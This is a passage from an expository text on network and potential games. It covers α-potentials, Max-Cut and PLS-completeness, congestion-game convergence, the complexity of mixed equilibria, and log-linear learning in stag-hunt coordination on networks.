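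If the influences are weak enough, best replies converge even on a ring. *A variational inequality framework for network games* (Parise and Ozdaglar, 2017) gives two conditions that do not require symmetry. One is δ‖G‖∞ < 1, where ‖G‖∞ is the largest total influence that neighbours have on any one player. The other is δ‖G‖₂ < 1, where ‖G‖₂ is the largest factor by which the matrix G can lengthen a vector. Either condition guarantees a unique equilibrium, and players converge to it even if they all make best replies at once.

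Large networks often violate these conditions. If N players are all neighbours of each other, ‖G‖₂ and ‖G‖∞ both equal N − 1, so with 101 players δ must be below 0.01 to satisfy either condition. The lowest eigenvalue of G is −1 for any N, so the potential of this symmetric game guarantees uniqueness for every δ below 1. In a star where the centre influences everyone and nobody influences the centre, ‖G‖₂ is √(N − 1), but ‖G‖∞ is 1.

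### Approximate potentials

*Asymmetric Network Games* (Rokade, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses approximate potentials for networks that are neither symmetric nor weakly connected in this sense. A function P is an α-potential if, whenever one player changes effort, the change in P differs from the change in that player's payoff by at most α. When P is at its maximum, no player can gain more than α by changing effort. Unlike the factor α used for vehicles of different sizes, this α is an amount of payoff, so a 2α-equilibrium is an ε-equilibrium with ε = 2α.

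For quadratic payoffs, Rokade and colleagues replace the two influences on each link by their average:

P = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ²/2) − Σ ½(hᵢⱼ + hⱼᵢ)xᵢxⱼ,

where the last sum again counts each pair once. If player i raises effort by d, the change in P differs from the change in i's payoff by ½d|Σⱼ(hᵢⱼ − hⱼᵢ)xⱼ|. With efforts between 0 and 1, this is at most

α = ½ maxᵢ Σⱼ |hᵢⱼ − hⱼᵢ|.

So α grows with the largest total asymmetry in any one player's links, regardless of how strong the links are. A closely related sum appears in *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* (2026), where players control states that change randomly over time.

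Rokade and colleagues adapt two learning rules. In the first, players take turns switching to a best reply, but only if they would gain more than α + ε. Each switch raises P by more than ε. Since P is bounded, the switching stops after at most order 1/ε switches, and nobody can then gain more than α + ε by switching. Setting ε = α gives a 2α-equilibrium.

The other rule is a version of gradient play in which players change their effort only if the slope of their payoff exceeds 2α/L in size, where L is the length of the interval of possible efforts. The slope of P differs from the slope of the player's payoff by at most α/L, so the two have the same sign whenever a player moves, and small enough simultaneous steps raise P. If a player's payoff is concave in their own effort and its slope is at most 2α/L in size, they can gain at most 2α by changing their effort, because no change can exceed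 L.

Both rules require players to know α or an upper bound on it. Players cannot infer either from their own payoffs, because α depends on how much each player affects the others.

The guarantee can also hold trivially. In the ring of three players, the formula gives α = 1, but no player can gain more than 1/2 by changing effort, so every profile is a 2α-equilibrium. If each directed link in a network of N players exists with probability one half, about half of each player's possible connections are one-way, and α grows in proportion to N.

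Rokade and colleagues show that α stays small for some networks, but these networks are almost symmetric. In their sparse random network, each directed link has a probability of at most 1/Nʳ with r > 2, so when N is large the network usually has no links. They also ran simulations with 100 players who were all connected by a mix of positive and negative links. Apart from rare sign errors, the influences in the two directions of a link differed by at most two millionths. The average α was 0.000078, while the norms ‖G‖₂ and ‖G‖∞ were about 19 and 99.

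| Rule | Runs that settled within 10,000 iterations | Average iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Best replies with a threshold | 100% | 851 |
| Gradient play with a threshold | 100% | 100 |
| Ordinary best replies | 89% | 1,828 |
| Ordinary gradient play | 95% | 110 |

The rules with a threshold settle more easily because they can stop before reaching an exact equilibrium. The runs that did not settle may have been converging slowly rather than cycling.

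The formula for α can also exaggerate how far a game is from having a potential. In the three-player example with a weighted potential, it gives α = 0.35 if the payoffs are not rescaled first. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Decision-Making among Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore choose multipliers that minimise the remaining asymmetry before they construct the α-potential. In their model, each vehicle steers according to its own position and tries to avoid the others, but two vehicles may give each other unequal weight, for example because one has priority at a crossing. If the weights satisfy the cycle condition, the multipliers remove the asymmetry entirely and the minimum of the rescaled potential is an exact equilibrium.

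### How close a finite game is to a potential game

Candogan and colleagues had already measured the distance between two finite games by comparing how much a player gains from the same deviation in each and taking the largest difference. Rokade and colleagues note that a game has an α-potential exactly when it is within distance α of some potential game. The averaged potential above gives one such game, but another may be closer.

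To predict convergence, Bichler and colleagues use a score that divides the size of a game's potential part by the combined sizes of its potential and harmonic parts. The score ranges from 0 for matching pennies to 1 for the prisoner's dilemma. Unlike α, it does not limit how much a player can still gain. It also depends on the units of payoff, so doubling one player's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma lowers the score below 1 even though all best replies stay the same.

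Bichler and colleagues' learning rule, a form of mirror descent, converged more often in random games with higher scores. This may be partly because the rule can converge only to a strict pure equilibrium, where any player who deviates alone ends up worse off, and a high score makes such an equilibrium more likely. But the pattern also held among random games that all had a strict pure equilibrium.

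They also varied the balance between the potential and harmonic parts of several auctions and contests. In each game, the rule began to converge at about the score where a strict pure equilibrium appeared, but that score differed from game to game.

Bids, like efforts, can vary continuously, but the score applies only to finite games, so Bichler and colleagues restricted bids to evenly spaced values. The scores stabilised as the spacing became finer, but the number of pure equilibria could still change abruptly. For example, a first-price auction had two pure equilibria with 20 possible bids and one with 21.

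## Neighbours who split into two camps

Each player in this game joins one of two camps, whereas players in the effort game respond to their neighbours by degrees. Each link between players i and j has a weight wᵢⱼ, which is the same for both, and a player's payoff is the total weight of their links to players in the other camp. For example, the players could be radio transmitters choosing between two channels, where wᵢⱼ is the interference that i and j avoid by using different ones. The three radio pairs in the first section had no equilibrium because their interference, unlike these weights, was asymmetric.

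The potential P is the total weight of the links that cross between the camps. When a player switches camps, their crossing links stop crossing and their other links start to cross. Links between other players don't change, so P changes by exactly as much as the player's payoff. P is therefore an exact potential.

Each crossing link adds its weight to the payoffs of both its players, so the payoffs sum to 2P. Unlike in the traffic games, the profile with the best potential therefore also maximizes the players' total payoff. Finding it is the Max-Cut problem, which is NP-hard. An equilibrium only requires that no single player can raise P by switching. If no weight is negative, then in every equilibrium at least half of each player's link weight goes to the other camp, so at least half of the total weight crosses.

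Negative weights can represent friends, who lose by being in different camps. Fabrikant and colleagues describe the party affiliation game, a version in which players care only whether their reasons to stay in their party outweigh their reasons to leave, not by how much. In general, P is then only an ordinal potential.

### Four players in a line

Suppose A, B, C and D form a line. The link between A and B has weight 1, the link between B and C has weight 2, and the link between C and D has weight 3. All four start in the same camp and can make these improvement steps:

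| Step | Who switches | Weight gained | Weight lost | P afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | B | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | A | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | C | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | B | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | A | 1 | 0 | 6 |

At the end, all neighbours are in different camps, so all the weight is on links between the camps. A has switched three times, because each switch by B gave A a reason to move again. If B and D had switched first, the players would have reached an equilibrium in two steps. In a line of n players with weights 1, 2, …, n − 1, the slow order takes n(n − 1)/2 steps. For a hundred players, that is 4,950 steps, compared with 50 for the fast order.

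### Exponentially long improvement paths

If all weights are 1, each improvement step increases the number of crossing links by at least one, so there can be at most as many steps as links. With larger whole-number weights, each step still raises P by at least 1, so the number of steps is at most the total weight, which can be very large even in a small network.

Poljak proved in 1995 that if no player has more than three links, the length of every improvement path is at most proportional to the square of the number of players, whatever the weights. This bound fails with four links per player. In *Superpolynomial smoothed complexity of 3-FLIP in Local Max-Cut*, Michel and Scott (2023) construct a network of 8n + 4 players, some of whose links have negative weights, and a starting profile from which exactly one player can gain by switching at each step. The order of moves is therefore fixed,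 and the only improvement path has 6·3ⁿ − 4 steps, or about 21 billion for 164 players.

Most players in this network belong to chains of eight, arranged in levels. When the first player in a chain switches, the others follow one by one, and during this run they set off the chain below three times. One run of the top chain therefore causes three runs of the second, nine of the third, and so on.

An equilibrium can be easy to compute even when improvement is slow. Heimann, Hoang and Hougardy (2026), in *Exponential Local Search in Bounded-Occurrence MAX-CSP*, study players in a line who have five options each. Each pair of neighbours receives a common payoff that depends on both their choices. For 2n + 1 players, they give a starting profile from which the only improvement path has 2ⁿ⁺³ − 7 steps, or about 8.6 billion for 61 players. But a computer can quickly find the profile with the highest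 total payoff, which is an equilibrium, by working along the line and recording the highest total so far for each option of the current player. With two options per player, every improvement path on a line has at most on the order of n² steps.

### The class PLS

PLS stands for polynomial local search. A problem in this class has a set of possible solutions, each with a value and a list of neighbouring solutions. Polynomial-time algorithms must exist to produce a first solution, compute any solution's value, and find a better neighbour or confirm that none exists. The task is to find a local optimum, a solution with no better neighbour. In the two-camps game, the solutions are the profiles, the value is P, and neighbouring profiles differ in one player's camp. A local optimum always exists, but the definition does not limit how many improvements it takes to reach one.

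A problem in PLS is complete if every other problem in PLS reduces to it. A reduction from problem A to problem B quickly turns any instance of A into an instance of B, and quickly turns any local optimum of the new instance back into a local optimum of the original. A fast method for one complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in PLS, but nobody has found one.

Schäffer and Yannakakis proved in 1991 that finding a pure equilibrium of the two-camps game is PLS-complete. Elsässer and Tscheuschner (2010), in *Settling the Complexity of Local Max-Cut (Almost) Completely*, showed that this remains true even if no player has more than five links. Heimann and colleagues list the case of four links as open.

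Large weights alone do not make the problem hard. Scheder and Tantow (2025), in *Lexicographic PLS-complete problems*, note that if the weights are distinct powers of two, even the best cut is easy to find. It is enough to go through the links from heaviest to lightest and make each one cross the cut unless earlier decisions rule that out, because each weight exceeds all the smaller ones combined.

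### What this means for drivers

The two-camps game is also a congestion game. Each link of weight w becomes two resources, one for each camp. A resource has cost 0 if one player uses it and cost w for each player if two do. On each of their links, players use the resource for their own camp. A player's cost is then the total weight of their links to players in the same camp, so any switch lowers that cost by as much as it raises the player's payoff in the original game.

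Fabrikant and colleagues used a similar construction, with groups of three players, to prove PLS-completeness for general congestion games. They also proved it for games in which all players have the same options, and for games in which drivers on a road network have different origins and destinations. *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008) reports that the network result holds even for linear delays. Some of these games have starting profiles from which every equilibrium is exponentially many improvement steps away. Finding an equilibrium that the players can reach from a given start is PSPACE-complete, and so at least as hard as any problem in NP.

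Fabrikant and colleagues gave a polynomial-time method for finding an equilibrium when all n drivers share an origin and a destination. It replaces each road with n lanes that hold one driver each. The first lane takes as long as the road would with one driver, the second as long as it would with two, and so on. The earlier road that took 5, 7 or 12 minutes becomes three lanes that take 5, 7 and 12 minutes. If delays never fall with traffic, the routing with the lowest total delay fills each road's faster lanes first, so its total delay equals Rosenthal's potential. Standard minimum-cost flow algorithms find this minimum, which is an equilibrium. The method does not work for drivers with different destinations, because a flow does not specify which driver goes where.

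Drivers who improve their routes individually may still take very long to reach an equilibrium. In *On the Impact of Combinatorial Structure on Congestion Games*, Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking (2006) show that even when all drivers share an origin and destination, from some starting profiles every sequence of best replies that reaches an equilibrium is exponentially long.

### Matroids make best replies fast

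Ackermann and colleagues also found which kinds of options guarantee fast improvement. If each player's options are the bases of a matroid, such as any three servers from a list, players who take turns making best replies reach an equilibrium after at most n²mr steps, whatever the delay functions. Here n is the number of players, m the number of resources, and r the largest number of resources a player uses. If a hundred players each choose one of 20 servers, the bound is 200,000 steps.

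The proof sorts all possible delays in the game from shortest to longest and replaces each with its rank. There are at most nm different ranks. With matroid bases, a best reply consists of one-for-one swaps. No swap leads to a slower resource, and at least one leads to a faster one. A best reply therefore lowers the player's total rank as well as their total delay. Rosenthal's potential, computed with ranks instead of delays, falls by at least 1 each time. It starts at n²mr or less, because it is the sum of at most nr ranks of at most nm each.

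The argument fails for routes through a network. A driver may replace a 10-minute road with two roads of 4 and 5 minutes, and whether that is an improvement depends on the actual times, not just their order. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the matroid condition on players' individual options cannot be weakened. If the options lack this structure, even after removing those that are never worth choosing, some games built from them have exponentially long best-reply paths.

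### Ignoring small gains

Chien and Sinclair (2011), in *Convergence to approximate Nash equilibria in congestion games*, let players switch only if they would save more than a fraction δ of their cost. Switching then stops at an approximate equilibrium. They prove that the number of switches is polynomial in n and 1/δ if the game meets these conditions:

- All players have the same options.
- Delays are positive and never fall with use.
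- One more user multiplies a resource's delay by at most a fixed factor J.

The reason is easiest to see if the player with the largest saving always moves first. Rosenthal's potential P is at most the sum of all players' costs, so the player with the highest cost has a cost of at least P/n. If that player can save a fraction δ of this cost, P falls by at least δP/n. Otherwise, some other player can save a fraction δ of their own cost by switching. The highest-cost player could choose the same option at no more than J times the other player's new cost, but would not save a fraction δ by doing so. The other player's present cost must therefore be at least 1/J of the highest cost, so P falls by at least δP/(Jn).

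The number of switches is therefore at most (Jn/δ) ln(P₀/P_min), where P₀ is the potential at the start and P_min its minimum. For a hundred players with J = 2, δ = 0.1 and a starting potential a thousand times the minimum, the bound is about 14,000. Chien and Sinclair also allow other orders of moves, as long as no player has to wait indefinitely for a turn. Their theorem covers some games in which finding an exact equilibrium is PLS-complete.

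The two-camps game in its congestion form breaks two of these conditions, because players have different options and the second user raises a resource's cost from zero to w. Skopalik and Vöcking proved in *Inapproximability of Congestion Games* that, without such conditions, finding an α-approximate equilibrium of a congestion game is PLS-complete for any computable factor α > 1.

Scheder and Tantow's short proof starts with a list of conditions in order of priority, each of which concerns up to four true-or-false variables. Each condition counts for more than all lower ones combined, and they prove that it is PLS-complete to find values that no single change can improve. In the corresponding game, each variable is a player with two options, and a violated condition with priority j gives each of its players a penalty of (1 + α)ʲ. Suppose a player improves by switching, and the most important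 condition the switch affects has priority j. The player's total penalty was at least (1 + α)ʲ before the switch. Afterwards, it is at most the sum of all lower penalties, which is less than (1 + α)ʲ/α. Every improvement therefore cuts the player's total penalty by more than a factor of α, so every α-approximate equilibrium is also exact.

This proof needs penalties that grow exponentially. Scheder and Tantow can also use polynomial delays, but only if the degree grows with the number of conditions. If the degree is fixed and no coefficient is negative, the coordinated procedure of Caragiannis and colleagues remains fast. With linear delays and vehicles of equal size, *Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* achieves any approximation factor above 2, even if drivers have different options.

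### Slightly random weights

Exponentially long paths also depend on precise weights. Suppose each weight is drawn independently at random from between −1 and 1, with a probability density of at most φ. A larger φ allows more precise weights. For example, a weight drawn uniformly from an interval of width 0.01 has a density of 100.

If a player has d links, the gain from switching is the sum of d weights, each with a plus or minus sign. A network of n such players has at most n2ᵈ possible gains. Each gain has a probability of at most φη of lying between 0 and η. If η = 1/(100φn2ᵈ), the chance that every improvement step raises P by at least η is therefore at least 99%. Since P can rise by at most nd/2 in total, the players need at most 50φdn²2ᵈ steps. If d is no more than log₂ n, this bound is at most 50φn³ log₂ n. Elsässer and Tscheuschner proved that the number of steps is probably polynomial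 whenever d is of order log n.

With more links per player, there are too many possible gains for this argument, so proofs have to consider several moves together. *Smoothed complexity of local Max-Cut and binary Max-CSP* (2019) bounds the number of steps by φ times n to a power of order √(log n), with high probability, for every network and any order of moves. This bound grows slightly faster than any polynomial. If all players are neighbours, the best known bound is of order φn^7.83, from *Improving the smoothed complexity of FLIP for max cut problems* (2018). *Local max-cut in smoothed polynomial time* (2016) conjectures that the true number of steps is close to linear in this case.

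Random perturbations also help in congestion games. *A Smoothed FPTAS for Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2023) proves that if the delays are slightly random, players can reach a (1 + ε)-approximate equilibrium in expected polynomial time from any starting point, whatever order they move in. The hard games of Skopalik and Vöcking therefore depend on exact delays.

These results require players to move one at a time. Michel and Scott let up to three players switch together whenever this raises P. In some networks, the process can then take a number of steps exponential in √n, even with weights drawn uniformly from an interval. The long sequences include moves in which one of the three players could have raised P more by switching alone.

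### Mixed equilibria

Players who cannot find a pure equilibrium quickly might accept a mixed one, which is trivial to find in the two-camps game. If everyone tosses a fair coin to choose a camp, either camp gives each player half of their total link weight on average, so nobody can gain by changing strategy.

This does not work if players also have other reasons to prefer a camp. In a network coordination game, each link is a two-player game that pays both players the same amount, and a player's payoff is the sum over their links. The two-camps game is one example, but the payoffs can also favour one action over the other. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan, 2026) proves that finding an exact mixed equilibrium is CLS-complete in these games, even with two actions per player. It proves the same for network congestion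 games with linear delays.

CLS, or continuous local search, covers problems such as finding a point where gradient descent stops, in which both the potential and the rule for improving it are continuous. Fearnley, Goldberg and colleagues proved that CLS contains exactly the problems in both PLS and PPAD. PPAD is the class for which finding a Brouwer fixed point, or a mixed equilibrium of an arbitrary finite game, is complete. Finding a mixed equilibrium of a potential game is in both classes, since the potential and Brouwer's theorem each guarantee that one exists. It may therefore be easier than finding a pure equilibrium, but a fast method for it would also solve every problem in CLS quickly.

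To prove completeness, Anagnostides and colleagues start from a problem already known to be CLS-complete, which is to find a KKT point of a quadratic polynomial p whose variables lie between 0 and 1. At a KKT point, no small change in one variable lowers p to first order. When each player has two actions, the mixed equilibria of a coordination game are the KKT points of the negative of its expected potential, where the variables are the players' probabilities. But this function never contains a squared variable, because no player has a link to themselves.

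Replacing each variable z with two copies, x and y, and each z² with xy can create minima where the copies disagree and neither value is a solution for z. For example, the only KKT point of z² − z is z = 1/2. With two copies, twice this function becomes 2xy − x − y, which is lowest when one copy is 0 and the other is 1. These minima are the pure equilibria of a game between two neighbours who want to be in different camps.

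Anagnostides and colleagues therefore add a second way to recover a solution. They place a fine grid over the possible values of p's variables. If no single step on the grid lowers p, the grid point is close enough to a KKT point that a fast method can compute an exact one from it. Finding such a grid point is a problem in PLS, so Schäffer and Yannakakis's reduction turns it into a two-camps game. For each player of that game, the final coordination game has two control players and a separate set of copies of p's variables. In every equilibrium, the two controls in a pair choose action 1 with the same probability, which leaves two cases:

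- If some pair of controls randomises, both must be indifferent between their actions. The payoffs link this indifference to the copies in such a way that it cancels the force that would drive them apart. The copies then agree, and their common values are a KKT point of p.
- If no control randomises, the controls' actions form a pure equilibrium of the two-camps game. It translates back into a grid point, and from there into a KKT point of p.

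Every equilibrium therefore leads to a solution of the original problem. Anagnostides and colleagues extend the result to traffic by adapting a construction from Ackermann and colleagues that turns each action into a route through a road network.

The result also limits how fast players can learn. If a rule that a computer can simulate quickly always led players to an exact mixed equilibrium in polynomially many rounds, simulating it would solve every problem in CLS in polynomial time. The same limit applies to the regret-based rules in a later section, which can converge slowly.

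### When everyone switches at once

As in the effort game, players who all make best replies at the same time may never settle. Suppose all weights are positive and everyone starts in the same camp. Every player wants to leave, so they all move to the other camp, then all move back in the next round, and so on for ever, with P staying at zero.

This can also happen when both camps have members. *Local approximation of the Maximum Cut in regular graphs* (2019) describes networks of an outer and an inner ring in which all players switch in every round if each ring starts as one camp. The same happens in the prism from the previous section if each triangle starts as one camp. Every player then has two neighbours in their own camp and one in the other, so all six keep switching. Only three of the nine links ever cross between the camps, although seven could.

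Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025), in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, study how often such cycles occur when the potential of each profile is an independent random number. They prove that with two players and sufficiently many actions, play almost always enters a two-round cycle. The chance that it does so within about 16 rounds is at least 99%.

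With two players, each player's action is a best reply to the other's previous action, which was itself a best reply to the first player's action one round earlier. Simultaneous play therefore consists of two separate chains of best replies, and each chain ends at an equilibrium. If one chain ends at (a, b) and the other at (a′, b′), the players alternate between (a, b′) and (a′, b). This is what happens when two neighbours keep switching camps together.

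In simulations by Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues, games with three or four players usually reached a pure equilibrium, more reliably as the number of actions grew. With three players and 50 actions each, simultaneous best replies took roughly a thousandth of the time of a standard gradient-based learning rule but ended at slightly lower payoffs. No one has yet proved convergence for more than two players. The simulated games have no network structure, and in the two-camps game any number of players can keep switching for ever.

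A little randomness prevents this. If each player independently keeps their current camp with some fixed probability in every round, there is always a chance that only one player moves, which is an ordinary improvement step. Eventually, enough of these steps occur in a row to reach a pure equilibrium, and players stay there if they switch only when they gain.

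## Neighbours who choose a common standard

People who choose a messaging app or a file format want to match their neighbours, whereas players who split into two camps often want to differ from theirs. Suppose each player picks standard A or B, uses it with every neighbour, and receives the sum of the payoffs from their links. Each link is a stag hunt, a game in which the best joint outcome is the riskier one to aim for.

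| | Neighbour uses A | Neighbour uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Player uses A | payoffs 4, 4; potential 1 | payoffs 0, 3; potential 0 |
| Player uses B | payoffs 3, 0; potential 0 | payoffs 2, 2; potential 2 |

A player who switches from A to B loses 1 if the neighbour uses A and gains 2 if the neighbour uses B. So if a mismatch has potential 0, two A users must have potential 1 and two B users potential 2. The sum over all links,

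P = (number of links with A at both ends) + 2 × (number of links with B at both ends),

is an exact potential of the whole game, because a switch affects only the player's own links.

All-A and all-B are both pure equilibria. A player with d neighbours who deviates alone loses d in the first and 2d in the second. A player prefers B when more than a third of their neighbours use it. On a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, a single B neighbour is enough, so there are no other pure equilibria. On a square grid, a player needs two B neighbours out of four. A rectangle of B users at least two players wide can therefore persist among A users, since its corner players have two B neighbours and nobody outside has more than one. Finding an equilibrium is trivial here, unlike in the hard coordination games of the previous section, but it is less obvious which one the players will reach.

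### Log-linear learning

In log-linear learning, one randomly drawn player revises in each round. The player calculates the payoff from each standard given the neighbours' current choices, and picks each with probability proportional to exp(β × payoff). At β = 0 both standards are equally likely, and as β grows the choice approaches a best reply. A ring player with two A neighbours would get 8 from A and 6 from B, so picks B with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)), which is 12% at β = 1 and 1.8% at β = 2. The rule is uncoupled, but players must know the payoff they would have received from the action they did not take.

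In the long run, the share of rounds that the players spend at profile a is

π(a) = exp(βP(a))/Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(βP) over all profiles. To see why, take two profiles a and b that differ only in player i's action. With n players, the chance of moving from a to b in one round is exp(βuᵢ(b))/(nS), where S is the sum of exp(β × payoff) over i's actions. The chance of moving back is exp(βuᵢ(a))/(nS), with the same S, because nobody else has changed. The ratio of the two chances is

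exp(β[uᵢ(b) − uᵢ(a)]) = exp(β[P(b) − P(a)]) = π(b)/π(a).

So π(a) times the chance of moving from a to b equals π(b) times the chance of moving back, a condition called detailed balance. If the profiles have distribution π, moves in the two directions cancel out and the distribution stays the same. Since players can get from any profile to any other, π is the only distribution that stays the same.

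In a network with m links, P is 2m at all-B and m at all-A, so the players spend exp(βm) times as many rounds at all-B as at all-A. For ten players on a ring with β = 1, that factor is about 22,000, and the players are at all-B in 76% of rounds. With 100 players on a ring, they are at all-B in only 6% of rounds, because somebody has usually just made a mistake, but on average 96% of the players use B.

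### Why B wins although A pays more

Everyone earns twice as much at all-A as at all-B, but P measures incentives to deviate, not welfare. A player loses 2 by switching to A when the neighbour uses B, but only 1 by switching to B when the neighbour uses A. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called the action with the larger loss from switching away risk-dominant. It is also the better choice for a player who thinks the neighbour is equally likely to use either standard. In the stag hunt, B then yields 2.5 on average and A yields 2. If B yielded 1 instead of 3 against an A user, the loss from abandoning B would still be 2, but the loss from abandoning A would rise to 3, and log-linear learning would favour all-A.

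In 1993, Lawrence Blume connected log-linear learning to statistical physics, where π is known as the Gibbs distribution. As β grows, π concentrates on the profiles with the highest potential, which in this game means all-B. Peyton Young reached a similar conclusion the same year for players who err with a small fixed probability ε, regardless of how much payoff the error loses. The result follows from counting the errors needed to switch standards. If n players are all neighbours, about n/3 of them must err before the rest switch from A to B, and about 2n/3 before the rest switch back. These events have probabilities of order ε^(n/3) and ε^(2n/3), so as ε shrinks, the players spend almost all their time at all-B.

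Blume's formula depends on an exact potential. Arava (2018), in *Social Network Analysis Using Coordination Games*, divides each player's payoff by the total strength of that player's ties, so the game has only a weighted potential. The ratio in the detailed-balance argument then contains the weight of the player who moves, so exp(βP) no longer balances the moves of players with different weights.

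### Which games on graphs have a potential

Babichenko and Tamuz (2014), in *Graphical potential games*, derived the form of the exact potential when each player's payoff depends only on their own action and their neighbours' actions. A clique is a set of players who are all neighbours of each other, and it is maximal if no other player could be added. The potential is always a sum of local potentials, one for each maximal clique, and each local potential depends only on the actions of that clique's members. Conversely, every such sum is the potential of some game on the network. A player's payoff is the sum of the local potentials of the maximal cliques they belong to, plus a term that depends only on their neighbours' actions.

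The proof uses probability theory. If i and j are not neighbours, j's action has no effect on what i gains by switching. In the distribution proportional to exp(P), the actions of i and j are therefore independent given everyone else's actions. A distribution with this property is called a Markov random field. By the Hammersley–Clifford theorem, a Markov random field that gives every profile a positive probability is a product of factors, one per maximal clique, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Conversely, *Separable games* (2020) derives the Hammersley–Clifford theorem from a result about games.

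The function exp(P) also gives the long-run distribution of log-linear learning at β = 1, and other values of β only rescale P, so the result describes how players' choices are correlated. Once a player's neighbours' choices are known, the choices of more distant players don't help predict that player's choice.

Ortiz (2015), in a paper also called *Graphical Potential Games*, points out that in a network without triangles, each local potential involves only the two players on one link. In a triangle, a local potential can involve all three players. For example, three people who are all neighbours might each get 1 only if all three use B, and no sum over pairs can reproduce that. For network games without a potential, *Graphical Games and Decomposition* (2020) shows that the potential and harmonic parts defined by Candogan and colleagues are themselves games on an undirected graph.

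The decomposition also limits how often one player can switch. Babichenko and Tamuz's bound implies that in the stag hunt on a square grid, no player switches more than 1,800 times along any improvement path, however large the grid. Their proof fixes one player and multiplies each link's contribution to the potential by 7/8 for each step of distance from that player. No improvement step lowers this discounted potential, and each switch by the chosen player raises it by at least 1. On a grid, the number of links grows slowly enough with distance that the discounted potential is bounded regardless of the grid's size. On a binary tree, the number of links doubles with each step and the argument fails. If players there want to match their neighbours, the player at the root may switch log₂((n + 1)/2) times.

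### Waiting times and the shape of the network

The long-run distribution is of little use if the players take too long to approach it. Suppose everyone uses A and a group then adopts B. Each link inside the group raises the potential by 1, and each link from the group to an outsider lowers it by 1. The group is therefore hard to assemble if, at some stage, the members who have switched have many more links to players still using A than to each other.

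On a ring, the first player to adopt B lowers P by 2. Each of that player's neighbours then has one neighbour using B and gains 1 by switching to B, so P only rises from then on. At β = 2, stretches of B start at many places on the ring at once and grow at both ends. About half of the players use B after roughly ten revisions each, however long the ring is.

On a grid, P is 4 below its starting value after the first player adopts, 5 below after the second and 6 below after the third. It recovers to 4 below when a fourth player completes a two-by-two block. To extend the block, one player beside it must adopt at a loss of 1, and the next player along that side then gains 2 by adopting. Breaking up the block starts with a loss of 2, so at low noise the block tends to grow. *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models* (Montanari and Saberi, 2008) compares this to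 nucleation in physics, where a droplet spreads once it exceeds a critical size.

If all n players are neighbours, P keeps falling until a third of them have adopted.

| Network | Smallest possible fall in P on the way out of all-A |
|---|---|
| Ring | 2 |
| Large square grid | 6 |
| 10 players, all neighbours | 18 |
| 100 players, all neighbours | 1,683 |

At low noise, the waiting time grows like exp(β × fall), so lowering the noise makes selection sharper but slower. With ten players who are all neighbours, all-B is exp(45β) times as likely as all-A in the long run, but the wait to leave all-A is of order exp(18β) revisions. Raising β from 0.5 to 1 increases both, and the wait grows from about 8,000 revisions to about 66 million, ignoring constants.

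Glenn Ellison had already drawn this contrast in 1993. He found that play converges very slowly when everyone in a population interacts with everyone else, but quickly when players are arranged on a ring and interact only with those within a fixed distance. He concluded that history determines the outcome when interaction is global, while evolutionary forces may determine it when people interact with few neighbours.

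Montanari and Saberi show that the fall in P depends on where the links go rather than on how many neighbours each player has. In the stag hunt on a random network where everyone has the same number of neighbours, even just four, the fall is proportional to n because every moderately large group has many links to players outside it. In networks whose links only join players close together in space, the fall stays bounded as n grows. Small-world networks, which add some random long-distance links to a grid, lie in between if the long links are rare enough. B then spreads across most of the network, but players in small, densely connected regions hold out.

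A related measure is the mixing time, the number of rounds until the distribution of play is close to π from any starting profile. For games in which neither standard is risk-dominant, Montanari and Saberi cite a proof that the mixing time is at most exponential in the network's cutwidth. The cutwidth is the largest number of links crossing any gap between players when they are lined up to make that number as small as possible. It is 2 for a ring and about n²/4 if all players are neighbours.

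### Fast spread at moderate noise

These long waits depend on very low noise. *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection* (Kreindler and Young, 2011) studies a large population in which everyone responds to the share x of B users, and payoffs are averages instead of sums. With the stag hunt's payoffs, B's payoff exceeds A's by 3x − 1, so a player revising their choice picks B with probability 1/(1 + exp(β(1 − 3x))).

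In a large population, the share x of players using B rises as long as the probability that a revising player picks B is above x. At β = 4, the probability equals x when 2.4% of the population use B, and adoption stalls there for a time that grows exponentially with the population. At β = 2.5, the probability stays above x until almost everyone uses B, and half the population does so after about six revisions per player. The stall disappears when β falls below about 3.1, where a player surrounded by A users picks B about 4% of the time. Kreindler and Young prove that when β is at most 2, which means an error rate of at least 12%, B spreads fast however small its advantage.

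At β = 2.5, a population of 100 players drifts into profiles with 33 B users, although the potential alone would suggest a long wait here too. Any one of these profiles is about exp(42) times less likely than all-A, but there are about exp(61) of them. At higher β, the fall in potential outweighs the number of profiles.

Apparent noise in players' choices may reflect differences in taste rather than error. Kreindler and Young note that a population with fixed differences in taste behaves like one whose members make random errors, if the tastes follow a suitable distribution.

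Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2019), in *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, bound the waiting time for any network, even if its links run one way or change over time. They replace the reviser's probability of picking B with a straight line that lies below it. The line describes a player who sometimes tosses a biased coin and otherwise copies a random neighbour. Every action then traces back to a coin toss or to the initial profile, and the expected number of players whose actions trace back to a toss grows at a rate that does not depend on the network.

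For the stag hunt with average payoffs at β = 2.5, their bound on the expected time until half the players use B is about 243 revisions per player. An earlier bound by Kreindler and Young, for networks where all players have the same number of neighbours, is 42 revisions per player. Neither bound applies much above β = 3.1, because the line would have to start below zero.

B can lose its majority after reaching it. Arieli and colleagues show that in large networks where every player has the same number of neighbours, high adoption lasts for a time exponential in n. In a star, the outer players follow the centre, so B spreads quickly once the centre adopts it and can collapse just as quickly when the centre makes a mistake.

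### More links make coordination more reliable

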